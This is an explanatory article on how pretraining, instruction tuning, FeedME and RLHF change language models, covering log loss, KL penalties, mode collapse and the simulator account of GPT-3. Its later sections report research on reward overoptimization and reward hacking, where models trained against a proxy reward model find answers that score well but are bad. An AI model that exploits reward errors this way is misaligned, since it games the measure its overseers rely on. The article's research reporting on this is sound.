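# Did instruction tuning and RLHF end the human-imitator character of chat models?

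## What is a human imitator, and what do instruction tuning and RLHF change in its training?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build chat systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from these networks in two phases. First, they train the network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous collection of documents, nearly all written by people. This produces a base model. Then, in post-training, they train the base model to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, post-training consisted mainly of two techniques. In instruction tuning, the network learns from examples of instructions with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it learns from people's judgements of its own answers.

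In an obvious sense, a base model imitates the people who wrote its training text. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, found this reassuring, because a system that copies human writing seemed safer to them than one trained to get results. In 2022 and 2023, several of them argued that post-training was turning the imitators into optimizers. Whether they were right depends on what "imitator" means and what each stage of training does.

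### Predicting the next token

The unit of prediction is the token: a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training goes through real documents position by position. From the sentence "The cat sat down" the network has to predict "cat" after "The", then "sat" after "The cat", and so on. At each position the training program computes the log loss,

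$$\text{loss} = -\log_2 q(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $q$ is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of one half costs one bit, and the cost grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The program then adjusts the network's weights to bring the average loss down.

Training with log loss pushes a model towards the whole spread of what people write, including minority choices, which is a different task from guessing the most likely word. Suppose that 70 of every 100 people who write "Could I have a cup of" go on to write "tea", and 30 write "coffee". A model that gives tea 99% and coffee 1% ranks the right word first, but its average loss is 2.00 bits, because it loses 6.6 bits each time the next word is "coffee". A model that gives each word 50% does better, with an average loss of 1 bit.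 The 70/30 model has an average loss of 0.88 bits, the lowest of any split. In general, expected log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies.

Two quantities make this exact. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. The 0.88 bits above is the entropy of the tea and coffee writers, and no predictor can get a lower average loss without more information about who is writing.

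Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution $q$ is from another distribution $p$, from the standpoint of someone who draws outcomes from $p$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are the same. With $p$ as the writers (70/30) and $q$ as the overconfident model (99/1), it is 1.12 bits. Adding the entropy of 0.88 bits gives the loss of 2.00 bits. The expected loss is always this sum, and training cannot change the entropy of human writing, so it can reduce the loss only by shrinking the divergence.

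KL divergence depends on which distribution the outcomes are drawn from, and this matters a good deal for RLHF. The divergence is 1.12 bits when the outcomes come from the writers and 0.45 bits when they come from the 99/1 model. If the model instead gives coffee zero probability, the divergence over the writers' outcomes becomes infinite, because the model has ruled out something that happens, while the divergence over the model's own outcomes is only 0.51 bits. Log loss is measured on what the writers write, so a predictor always incurs a large loss for ruling out something that people really do write.

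To generate text, a program picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. If the model matched its training data perfectly, a thousand continuations of one prompt would look like a thousand written by people, with the usual share of mistakes, rudeness and changes of subject. Real models only approach this. They continue a prompt as a document, so a question may be followed by an answer or by nine more questions, as in an exam paper. OpenAI writes on its page for *davinci-002*, a later base model, that such models can produce language and code "but are not trained with instruction following". They aren't trained to be truthful either, so a good predictor of forum posts has to reproduce common errors about as often as people make them.

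The network never writes anything during this phase. Training compares each prediction with a document that already exists, and never measures the prediction's effects on the world.

### One predictor, many characters

People who had spent long hours with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, found it hard to classify. Depending on the prompt, it could plan like an agent, answer questions like an oracle, or do neither. In September 2022 janus, a pseudonymous researcher who had worked on the question at the alignment company Conjecture, proposed an answer that shaped much of the later debate. In this account, the network that predicts the text is a simulator, and anything that appears in the text it generates, such as a character, a narrator or an exam candidate, is a simulacrum.

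Janus compared GPT to the laws of physics. Those laws govern everything a student does in a chemistry exam, but a wrong answer is evidence about the student's knowledge, not about the laws. Similarly, a wrong answer from GPT-3 is evidence about the character the prompt produced, and another prompt may produce a character who knows the answer. In a story with a smuggler and a customs officer, the same network writes both characters' lines and drops either character when the scene changes. Janus therefore attributed goals and beliefs to the simulated characters, or simulacra, and held that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any aims, at any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own ability. Getting better at prediction does not make the characters more competent, because predicting an incompetent character accurately also takes skill.

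janus argued against a rival view of the network as an actor, an agent that wants only to play every part convincingly. Such an agent would behave in ways nobody had seen, such as steering conversations towards text that is easy to predict or resisting interruption. Training also doesn't encourage this behaviour, because the network's outputs never influence what it has to predict next. This is a strong argument about incentives, but a weaker one about what a particular network has learned. janus's own account was conditional and applied to a network that has really taken up the task its developers set. janus supported it with conceptual argument and extensive first-hand use of GPT-3, but no controlled experiments.

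The account also covered only predictors, and janus left for later work the question of how far RLHF and similar methods would move a model away from simulation.

### The stages of post-training

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) gave the standard description of those methods in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from GPT-3 in three sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters, hired about 40 contractors as labelers, and named the resulting models InstructGPT.

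Instruction tuning came first. The labelers wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Some prompts came from users of OpenAI's programming interface (API), and the labelers made up others because few users sent GPT-3 plain instructions at first. A typical prompt might ask for a story about a wise frog. The network then trained on these answers with the same log loss as before, so formally only the text changed. A network that learned to predict the answers perfectly would still be an imitator, but of a few dozen contractors following written guidelines rather than the internet at large.

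Even at the stage where the loss is purely imitative, Ouyang and colleagues judged their models by human preference rather than accuracy of imitation. They trained for sixteen passes over the demonstrations, although the models began getting worse at predicting unseen demonstrations after the first. They continued because further passes raised people's ratings of the answers, and they chose the final version by its score under a model of human preference.

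OpenAI's next method, FeedME (short for "feedback made easy"), never appeared in that paper but produced several of the models that the public used. It is again supervised training, on human demonstrations and model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. Suppose a model gives short and long answers equally often, and labelers give the top rating to 40% of the short ones and 10% of the long ones. Four in five of the remaining answers are then short. A model that imitates them faithfully has 0.72 bits of entropy on the choice between short and long, down from 1 bit. Log loss still trains the model to match the distribution of its data, but people's ratings have already narrowed that distribution, and part of the text is machine-written.

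The models that wrote FeedME's training samples are only partly known. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reported asking Jan Leike, one of the leads of OpenAI's alignment team. Leike answered that the samples came from a mix of earlier trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those earlier models had been through RLHF, a model trained with FeedME would have picked up their habits without any reinforcement learning of its own.

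RLHF proper begins with a reward model. For each of some 33,000 prompts, Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers between four and nine answers to rank, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. A second network, of 6 billion parameters, learned to give every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single score $r(x,y)$. Apart from averaging over the pairs, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

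where $y_w$ is the answer that the labeler preferred, $y_l$ the one that lost, and $\sigma$ the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. The difference between two scores is thus the log odds that a labeler will prefer one answer to the other. A lead of 1 point predicts a preference 73% of the time and a lead of 3 points 95%. The judgements underneath are noisy. Labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and a reward model predicted the choices of labelers outside its training group about 70% of the time.

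Log loss depends on how often people write something, while the reward model's score reflects only how much a labeler would like it. An answer that one person in ten thousand would think of can therefore score higher than the answer everybody gives.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, with an algorithm by the name of proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model receives a prompt, writes a complete answer, gets one score for it, and the episode ends. PPO then adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The full objective that Ouyang and colleagues maximized is

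$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}\Big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi^{RL}(x)\big].$$

Here $\pi^{RL}$ is the model in training and $\pi^{SFT}$ is the instruction-tuned model it started from. The first expectation is over answers that $\pi^{RL}$ writes, and the second is over ordinary pretraining text. The coefficients $\beta$ and $\gamma$ weight the two added terms.

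The term with $\beta$ is the KL penalty. Averaged over the model's own answers, the logarithm in it is exactly the KL divergence of the new model from the old one. Ouyang and colleagues added it to stop the model from over-exploiting errors in the reward model. It also keeps some of the old spread, but less strictly than log loss would, because it averages over the new model's answers and so penalizes dropping an old answer less heavily. In the tea and coffee case, the penalty for giving up coffee entirely is at most 0.51 bits times $\beta$. The penalty also ties the model to the instruction-tuned version, which has already moved away from the base model. Korbak and Perez (2022) argued in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without any such penalty, maximizing reward unavoidably leads to a collapsed, degenerate distribution.

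The term with $\gamma$ is the original prediction objective on pretraining text, which Ouyang and colleagues added back because RLHF had lowered the models' results on several public language benchmarks. Adding it made little difference to labelers' preferences. Discussions of RLHF as a clean break tend to miss that the paper's main InstructGPT models were still trained partly as predictors during RLHF.

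The procedure worked very well by its own measure. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and they preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. That figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of good behaviour. Evidently the base model could already do some of what post-training achieved when given the right text to continue, which is roughly what one would expect from the simulator account. These figures reflect labelers' ratings of quality, not how human the answers were.

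### Which GPT-3 model had which training

Much of the early argument about RLHF rested on GPT-3 models that outsiders could use through OpenAI's API, but it is hard to tell from the models' names how OpenAI trained them. OpenAI described the methods in a "model index for researchers", which it has since withdrawn, though parts of it survive in copies. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the entries for text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. In January 2023, a Microsoft moderator listed the GPT-3.5 series from the index in a reply to Machida's *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?* (2023).

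| Model | Released | Starting point | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 2020 | None (original GPT-3) | Next-token prediction only |
| text-davinci-001 | Early 2022 | GPT-3 | FeedME |
| code-davinci-002 | First half of 2022 | None (GPT-3.5, text and code) | Base model, according to OpenAI |
| text-davinci-002 | First half of 2022 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | GPT-3.5; "an improvement on text-davinci-002" | PPO against reward models from human comparisons |
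| ChatGPT | November 2022 | An unnamed GPT-3.5 model | Supervised training on dialogues, then a reward model and PPO |

The index entry for text-davinci-002 surprised users, who for months had taken it for an RLHF model and blamed RLHF for its oddly repetitive confidence. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* withdrew that explanation in late 2022. The confusion was understandable, because OpenAI had published a paper on RLHF models and offered "InstructGPT" models on its API, mentioning in a side note to a blog post that the deployed versions used a "similar but slightly different" method. According to the index, no model on the API closely matched the paper's RLHF models.

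The table also shows which comparisons are useful. Comparing davinci with text-davinci-002 mixes the effect of FeedME with that of a different base model, which had a lot of code in its training data. Comparing code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-002 isolates FeedME much better, although according to at least one outside reconstruction of the family's history, code-davinci-002 had probably received some instruction tuning too. Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 is the closest to a test of adding reinforcement learning, but OpenAI used different data for different models and did not publish it.

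ChatGPT's training is less well documented. OpenAI stated on its announcement page that it fine-tuned ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022, and that human trainers ranked alternative replies for the reward model. AIwire (2022) quoted OpenAI's description of the supervised stage, in which trainers wrote whole conversations and "played both sides—the user and an AI assistant". AIwire also reported that ChatGPT was based on text-davinci-003, but this goes beyond OpenAI's statement and is best treated as unconfirmed.

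The older models are hard to go back and check because OpenAI set 4 January 2024 as the date for replacing the original GPT-3 base models and for developers to move off text-davinci-003. The replacement for davinci is davinci-002, a base model unrelated to text-davinci-002 despite the similar name.

### Four senses of "imitator"

With the training in view, the word "imitator" comes apart into four claims.

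In one sense, a model is a human imitator if its answers to a prompt have the same distribution as the text people would write there. Entropy and KL divergence measure this match, and next-token prediction trains for exactly that. Instruction tuning changes the text to be matched to text written by contractors. FeedME adds filtered machine-generated text to the training text. In reinforcement learning, matching is no longer the main aim but remains as a side constraint.

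Human range is the model's capacity to take on, when prompted, the voice and views of any of the many kinds of people who wrote its training data. A model may answer plain questions in one voice and still be able to produce others, so low entropy in those answers is weak evidence that it has lost its range. To test its range, someone has to prompt it for other voices. This sense of "human imitator" is the closest to the simulator account, in which one predictor can produce many characters.

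Another claim, human-sourced ability, is that what a model can do comes from human writing and goes no further than human writers can. The first part can be true without the second. janus denied the limit even for pure predictors, citing the Decision Transformer, a network that learns to continue recorded sequences of actions and outcomes. janus said it reached leading results even though it had learned from random sequences. A predictor that has learned how actions lead to outcomes can continue a record that opens with a better outcome than any of its demonstrators achieved. Preference training adds a source of information other than writing, because people can often recognize a good answer that they could not have produced.

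In the last sense, a human imitator is a model that pursues only the ends of the people it imitates. The safety argument for imitation relies most on this sense. Such a model can still do harm, since a faithful imitation of a swindler will swindle for as long as the imitation lasts, but it has no aim that persists from one prompt to the next and belongs to no author in the data. Reinforcement learning puts this in doubt because it scores whole answers by their effect on a rater, or on a model of a rater. The training objective alone isn't enough to tell whether the network acquires such an aim or only a new set of habits.

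Any of these can occur without the others. If a developer rewarded a model for fooling a program that detects machine-written text, its output would become statistically more like human text, even though the model was being trained to beat an opponent. A model that answered every prompt with the same polite sentence would have lost both its likeness to human text and its range, but it would still have no goals of its own.

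## What does preference training do to a model's probabilities in theory?

The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF has an exact solution under three idealized conditions: every answer has a fixed reward, the network can represent any probability distribution, and training continues until no change would improve the objective. Korbak and Perez describe this solution with and without the KL penalty. With the penalty, the trained model's distribution is the old one reweighted by reward, and the penalty's strength largely determines how much variety remains.

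### Maximizing reward alone

Suppose someone asks a model to name a cat, and the model has three replies: "Tom" with probability 0.5, "Felix" with 0.3 and "Olive" with 0.2. A reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. The expected reward is the average score, weighted by the model's probabilities:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x).$$

For the starting model this is 0.7. Moving one percentage point of probability from Felix to Olive adds 0.01, and moving one from Tom to Olive adds 0.02. The gain per point stays the same however little Tom and Felix have left, so the average reaches its maximum of 2 only when the model answers "Olive" every time. Entropy falls from 1.03 nats to zero. (A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

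Korbak and Perez stressed that the collapse would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible answer, so better raters wouldn't prevent it. They also cited earlier work on translation, summarization, story generation and code, where maximizing reward had made outputs less fluent and less diverse.

Korbak and Perez argued that a full distribution is useful even for translation and summarization, because it lets developers measure the model's uncertainty and because a model's single most likely output is often poor. They granted that there is a case for needing only a single best answer in these tasks.

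If two answers tie for the top score, every split of probability between them has the same expected reward. The objective therefore allows variety but does not favor it.

### Adding the KL penalty

With $\pi_0$ for the starting distribution and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, the objective is now

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) - \beta \sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

To find the maximum, write $r(x)$ as $\beta \ln e^{r(x)/\beta}$ and move it inside the logarithm:

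$$J_\beta(\pi) = -\beta \sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}.$$

This is almost a KL divergence, except that the terms $\pi_0(x)e^{r(x)/\beta}$ don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum $Z$ gives a proper distribution,

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

and the objective becomes

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the one best distribution.

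With $\beta = 1$, Tom keeps a weight of 0.5, Felix gets 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and Olive gets 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48. Dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives the second row of the table. The last two rows repeat the calculation with Olive's score lowered to 1, the same as Felix's.

| Case | Tom | Felix | Olive | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
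| Scores 0, 1, 2; β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Scores 0, 1, 2; β = 0.1 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | over 0.9999 | under 0.001 |
| Scores 0, 1, 1; β = 1 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 1.07 |
| Scores 0, 1, 1; β = 0.1 | under 0.0001 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

At $\beta = 1$, the model's most probable answer is different, but its entropy has barely changed. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 puts nearly all the probability on one answer.

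The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of new evidence and rescales the result. The starting model is the prior, and $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ measures how strongly the evidence "this answer is good" favours each reply. Generating replies with the starting model and discarding some of them would give the same distribution without any training. At $\beta = 1$, keeping every Olive, 37% of the Felixes and 14% of the Toms leaves the proportions in the table. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) applied this idea in *Agentic Monte Carlo*. They left a language model's weights unchanged, trained a second network to estimate future reward, and used it to copy promising attempts and drop poor ones. With enough attempts, this method outperformed baselines trained by reinforcement learning.

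Korbak and Perez concluded that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argued that reward maximization degenerates without a divergence term, while other methods that minimize a divergence work well without reinforcement learning, so the divergence term must account for RLHF's success. The RLHF conditioning hypothesis goes further, treating the trained model as a text predictor under a fixed condition. But the mathematics fits both descriptions, because the same $\pi^*$ maximizes an objective and results from updating a predictor. It determines the output probabilities but not how the network computes them.

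When $\beta$ is small, the Bayesian form also does little to guarantee that replies resemble human text. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reply that the starting model gives once in a billion times becomes as likely as one it gives almost every time if the rare reply scores 2.1 points higher. Searching for such rare, high-scoring replies is hard to distinguish from optimization.

### Ties and near-ties

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes $Z$:

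$$\frac{\pi^*(x_1)}{\pi^*(x_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(x_1)}{\pi_0(x_2)}\;e^{(r(x_1)-r(x_2))/\beta}.$$

When two replies have equal scores, the exponential is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same at any $\beta$. Felix and Olive stay at 3:2 in the last two rows of the table, even when the penalty is weak enough to eliminate Tom. At $\beta = 1$ entropy rises a little, because the reweighting takes probability from the most common reply. So the theory doesn't predict collapse among equally good answers. If a trained model gives only one of them, either the scores were unequal or training didn't reach the optimum.

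GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same ratio: in RLHF with a weak penalty, the optimum itself can be close to collapse. They calculated that with $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as commonly used, a score difference of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10<sup>43</sup> times as likely as an equally common rival. On a preference-trained reward model's scale, that difference means labelers would choose the better answer 52.5% of the time, which most people would call a tie. Exact ties must be rare because reward models produce continuous scores, and if raters favor familiar text, common answers would gain a further advantage.

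GX-Chen and colleagues also objected that when scores tie, a good answer that was rare before training stays rare. They call a solution diverse only if all high-reward answers have high probability. That standard suits a tool meant to suggest new molecules or story ideas, but it is a poor test of imitation. If people choose Felix and Olive in a ratio of 3:2, a model that keeps the ratio imitates them correctly. They also tried adding just enough reward to the rare good answers to cancel their disadvantage, and reported better quality and diversity in both language models and chemical models. This supports their claim that the objective causes a good part of the concentration.

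*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to contradict them. It proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every answer that starts with a nonzero probability keeps one. The theorem is correct but weak, because the remaining probability can be tiny. With scores of 0, 1 and 2 and $\beta = 0.1$, the answer "Tom" keeps a probability of about five in a billion.

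### A score for one answer at a time

Anyone who asks for ten cat names probably wants ten different ones. A typical reward model can't penalize repetition across replies, because it scores each reply separately and gives the best name the same score every time. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, pointed out that people's preferences depend on the whole distribution of a model's outputs, since the same model answers many other requests at the same time. He thought RLHF could still learn a sensible random mixture of outputs in the limit, but might need orders of magnitude more labels.

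The optimum amplifies any sampling noise left in the reward scores, so the number of labels matters. Suppose two names are equally good and equally common, and 6 of 10 raters happen to prefer the first. A reward model fitted to those ten comparisons scores the first name 0.41 points higher, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the trained model then produces it 98% of the time. With 10,000 comparisons, a typical chance result would be about 5,050 to 4,950, and the trained model would produce the first name 55% of the time.

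The KL penalty is the only term in the objective that depends on the distribution as a whole, and it can only preserve variety that the starting model already had.

Sometimes, though, developers want low variety. Christiano's example was a factual question to which the model gives an 80% chance of "yes". A sampler of possible human answers would answer "Yes" 80% of the time and "No" otherwise, while a good assistant would always answer "Probably". The assistant's answers have lower entropy and convey the uncertainty better. So a fall in entropy means the model has moved away from imitating the distribution of human answers, but on factual questions this can be an improvement.

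### Covering human text and staying within it

Prediction minimizes the forward divergence $D(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{model})$, which is an average over text that people wrote. KL-penalized reinforcement learning instead minimizes the reverse divergence derived above, $D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is an average over the model's own answers.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, offered this difference as a conceptual explanation for mode collapse. Minimizing forward divergence makes a model give probability to everything that people say, but does little to stop it from producing text that nobody would write. If human approval measures how probable an answer is in human text, RLHF does roughly the reverse. It keeps the model to things a person might say, without making it say all of them. They thought this might be an advantage for a model meant to predict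 people, because the model would less often produce text that no person would write. Any single reply from a collapsed model could pass for a person's, but a thousand of its replies would vary far less than replies from a thousand people.

The argument holds only if training stops short of the optimum, as they acknowledged. Its premise is also doubtful, because raters can like an answer that hardly anyone would write.

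Many researchers blame the reverse direction of KL divergence itself. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the narrowness of models trained for reasoning to reverse KL, and adds that forward KL is hard to use because it needs samples from the distribution that training is trying to reach. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that the usual intuition about the two directions comes from models too simple for their data. If one fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks, forward KL spreads the curve over both peaks and reverse KL places it over one. A model flexible enough to reproduce both peaks can reach zero divergence in either direction, and the results are then identical.

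Nor does it help very much to turn the penalty around and charge for $D(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ instead. GX-Chen and colleagues derived the optimum for that case,

$$\pi(x) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_0(x)}{\Lambda - r(x)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the original cat scores and $\beta = 0.1$, Olive gets about 95% and the other two names 2 to 3% each. That is much more variety than the reverse penalty leaves, but it is still heavy concentration. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves the general point: whatever share one names short of 100%, the best answer takes at least that share once its lead is large enough relative to $\beta$.

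In practice, the extra variety can hurt performance. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the forward and reverse penalties on a small model learning mathematics. The reverse penalty worked better, probably because the forward penalty kept entropy too high.

### Before training converges

The formula for $\pi^*$ describes the model that training would produce at convergence, but developers usually stop well before that. In the online discussion of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a reader asked whether people in practice use a much weaker penalty than the Bayesian reading needs. The respondent conceded that the equivalence holds only in the limit of convergence, and that nobody had determined how fast large models converge. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, also assume that models rarely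 train to convergence. Stopping early tends to keep a model close to its starting point even without an explicit penalty, but the path it takes may have its own biases.

TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, proposed one such bias. Their example is a model that completes "We had a" with "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for 0.5. PPO doesn't reinforce an answer by its reward directly. It uses the advantage, which is the reward minus an estimate of what the model usually gets. In the example this estimate simply equals the last reward. It starts at 0, with both words at 50%, and training goes as follows:

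1. The model writes "wedding". The advantage is 1, and the word's probability rises to 73%.
2. It writes "party". The advantage is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so "party" loses ground and "wedding" rises to 82%.
3. It writes "party" again. The advantage is now zero and nothing changes, but the estimate stays at 0.5.
4. It writes "wedding", which again looks better than expected, and the probability rises to 88%.

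The cycle can continue forever, so a modest, fixed difference in reward produces unlimited reinforcement. TurnTrout proposed comparing each reward with the estimate for the word chosen. Updates then stop once the estimates are right, with "wedding" at about 62%. In this simple setting, the method adds each reward to the logarithm of the starting probability, which gives exactly Korbak and Perez's optimum at $\beta = 1$.

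A commenter objected that fluctuating estimates are a known effect of a fixed learning rate and don't cause mode collapse, and blamed insufficient exploration instead. The commenter seems right that the fluctuations aren't the cause, because maximizing reward without a penalty leads to "wedding" every time even when the estimates are perfect. The toy example also exaggerates the speed of the collapse, because it adds the full advantage to a word's score at each step. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, derived that a standard update shrinks towards zero as the chosen answer approaches certainty.

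In MichaelEinhorn's experiments with a tiny network playing the prisoner's dilemma, PPO quickly settled on the best strategy. The modified method avoided settling on a single strategy, but it behaved inconsistently and may have been drifting towards random play. By the time TurnTrout published *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, he had come to doubt that its argument applied to chat models. In a footnote, he explains that he blamed RLHF for mode collapse in language models when he wrote the draft, but later evidence made him think it was less responsible.

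A stronger version of the argument needs no faulty estimates. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied an idealized learner that follows the exact gradient of expected reward. For any two answers $i$ and $j$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j,$$

where $p$ is an answer's current probability and $a$ its advantage over the current average. An answer's own probability multiplies the push it receives, because the model reinforces only what it samples. In the tied cat example, Felix and Olive both start with an advantage of 0.5, but Felix gets a push of 0.15 and Olive only 0.10. If one solves the equation without a KL penalty, Felix has 82% and Olive 17% by the time Tom has fallen to 1%. Their ratio has gone from 1.5 to nearly 5, although their scores never differed.

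Sinha and colleagues overstate their theorem when they call the resulting collapse inevitable whatever the regularization. A KL penalty changes the objective, and with any $\beta$ above zero the final optimum restores the 3:2 ratio. Elsewhere they write more carefully that the penalty "merely opposes this pressure". Whether the collapse happens in a real training run depends on the strength of the penalty and the length of training.

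Small experiments have given mixed results. Sinha and colleagues tested GRPO, a widely used relative of PPO, on a grid with four equally good regions, and it put most of its probability on one of them despite an entropy bonus. Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested GRPO on 100 actions with two equally good regions, and it kept both with any KL penalty above zero, as the theory predicts. But when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to find paths through graphs, again with a KL penalty, its routes varied fairly little until they rewarded variety directly.

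### Too much optimization

The argument so far takes the reward as correct. A model that optimizes hard against a real reward model eventually finds answers that score well and are bad. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). One fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human raters. They trained other reward models as proxies for it, optimized language models against the proxies, and tracked the gold score as the models moved away from their starting point. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the start, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

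$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d),$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the reward model. The score climbs roughly in line with $d$, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps improving.

The climb agrees with the formula for $\pi^*$. Mild reweighting raises expected reward by about $\sigma\sqrt{2}\,d$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards under the starting model. For the cat names at $\beta = 1$, this approximation gives a gain of 0.63, and the true gain is 0.65. The fall comes from errors in the proxy, which the formula does not cover.

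Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. By Hubinger and colleagues' account, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL distance from the starting model but not the gold score. The chart's caption describes the penalty's effect on the gold score "as being equivalent to early stopping". A reader in the online discussion of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* asked whether this had been quantified, since the charts were hard to compare by eye. Hubinger and colleagues inferred that limiting KL matters more than how one does it, though they noted that the higher proxy scores mean the penalized models had learned something different. The finding concerns only the gold score in one synthetic setup, and models with equal gold scores can differ greatly in how varied their outputs are.

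Later work has confirmed the rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, though a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds the problem in RLHF, in these direct methods and in the selection of answers after training. The effect of the amount of preference data is still unsettled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no clean law for it.

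KL divergence from the starting model is an incomplete measure of the danger of over-optimization. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) simulated reward models that misranked only the very best answers. Results looked acceptable at small divergences but collapsed at larger ones, so accuracy at the top of the scale matters most. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) kept models to the region where the reward model's predictions were reliable. Those models could move further from the starting model than models under a KL penalty could before losing gold score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that the KL penalty can fail altogether as a safeguard when reward errors are heavy-tailed.

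An explicit penalty does seem to matter for variety, as opposed to quality. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity fell throughout training without a penalty, and that adding one preserved some diversity but lowered training accuracy. How much a penalty hurts performance varies widely between tasks. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested penalties from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small model trained with automatically checked rewards, and compared them with a method that rehearses correct solutions from earlier in training. On one planning task, the strongest penalty kept diversity at its starting level, and the model solved 83% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 80% for rehearsal. On a mathematical task, the same penalty cut that success rate to 21%, while rehearsal reached 82%.

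## What happened to output diversity in the first instruction-tuned GPT-3 models?

Many people in AI alignment blamed RLHF for repetitive language models well before most of these experiments. Much of that view goes back to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which janus published on 8 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT appeared. The post described text-davinci-002, one of the instruction-following GPT-3 models on OpenAI's API, and its title originally ended with "due to RLHF".

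janus borrowed the term "mode collapse" from work on generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by fooling a second network and often end up producing only a few kinds. In language models, janus used it for a drastic bias towards particular completions and patterns.

### What janus observed

The first example was the question "Are bugs real?", which the original GPT-3, davinci, continued in many different ways. With text-davinci-002, janus got nearly the same reply every time, that there is no one answer to this question and individuals must decide for themselves. Many tokens had a probability above 99%, so sampling again changed very little. "Are AIs real?" produced almost the same text.

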